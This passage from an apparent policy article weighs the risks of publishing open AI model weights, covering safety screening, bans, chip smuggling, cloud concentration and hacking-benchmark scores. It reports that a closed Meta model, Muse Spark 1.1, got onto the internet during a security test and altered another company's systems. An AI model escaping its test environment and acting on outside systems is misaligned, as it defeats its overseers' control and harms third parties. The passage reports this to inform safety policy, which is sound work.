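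Amodei disagrees with the companies about whether openness helps defenders. In biology, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years, so defenders with the same model would still be at a disadvantage. Software developers, by contrast, can sometimes fix a flaw within days of finding it, although users still have to install the fix.

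The two sides agree that the government shouldn't ban open weights as a category. Deciding what to do with a model that fails a safety test is harder. MacCarthy argues that mandatory tests have no force unless the government can ban the models that fail, so a testing law would sometimes mean keeping weights private. The companies' letter opposes "premature restrictions", which leaves room for disagreement about how much evidence of danger would justify a restriction.

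### Screening and its critics

MacCarthy's case for screening starts with the similarity between open and closed models. A closed Meta model, Muse Spark 1.1, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason for the company to test it less thoroughly because of that.

Critics reply that such tests are pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards too. A stronger answer is that evaluators can remove the safeguards first and test the model without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

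Critics also say that a ban couldn't stop weights from spreading. MacCarthy points out that American law can reach the main download sites and cloud companies, and that most ordinary users would be put off if a model were available only through illegal channels. A ban would work better on a model that needs a data centre than on one that runs on a laptop. American law couldn't reach hosts abroad without international agreements, which is why MacCarthy and Amodei both want China to take part.

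Gomes warns that restrictions could move AI use to places where fewer people can see it. Users who lost legal access might turn to informal copies, foreign hosts or smuggled chips. The evidence for this is indirect. American authorities broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules, but not how many would seek out a banned model or whether total harm would rise.

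The argument about concentrated power has firmer evidence. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, of which 30 offered the specialised chips used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, compared with 52 in the rest of the world. Most countries can't train a leading model, so without open weights they would depend on a foreign company's API, with its prices and access rules.

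Restricting the release of model weights would also reduce outside scrutiny. The memorisation tests on Llama 3.1 70B, for example, relied on weights that Meta had published. Vetted researchers could still do some of this work if they were given private access, but the developer or a government would then choose who could check the model.

Developers may eventually be able to publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules, which could let a developer leave a dangerous module out of the published weights. Tse and colleagues say researchers have demonstrated this separation only at small scale.

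### What one more release adds

Marginal risk, the amount a release adds to what people can already do, depends on which people are in question. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities. A registered security company therefore has a different starting point from someone whom both companies have banned. Z.ai's ExploitBench results show the difference, assuming that the banned user has no access to a stronger hosted model:

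| User | Best model already available | Its score | Gain from GLM-5.3 (54.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered security company | Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | None |
| Banned user with enough computing power | Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 22.2 points |

The letter's signatories and its critics can both cite the second row, because it also applies to defenders whose work the closed models refuse, and who would benefit from the 22 points. The score doesn't measure whether attackers or defenders would gain more overall. By giving Hugging Face access with fewer restrictions, OpenAI reduces what one group of defenders would gain from open weights, but not what attackers would gain.

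A benchmark score can also exaggerate the danger. In July, the British and American institutes found that Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. This suggests that publishing Kimi K3 added little to the risk of the most serious attacks, but that conclusion may not apply to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai found considerably better at such tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open-weight models with leading hacking skills would probably make cyber threats grow much faster.

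For leaked training data, the comparison has little to do with a model's capability. A weak, outdated model that had memorised the clinic's letters could reveal information that no other model contains. Screening only the most capable models would miss this risk, and it would not help the patient that stronger models were already available to download.

The result also depends on how often the starting point changes. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out between June and August 2026, with ExploitBench scores of 24.4%, 32.2% and 54.4%. A rule that allowed each release to add up to 25 points to the best open-weight score would have permitted both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, even though the best score more than doubled in about three months. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review how much a series of releases has added. Comparing each new model with those available a year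 earlier, as well as with the latest one, would show that increase.
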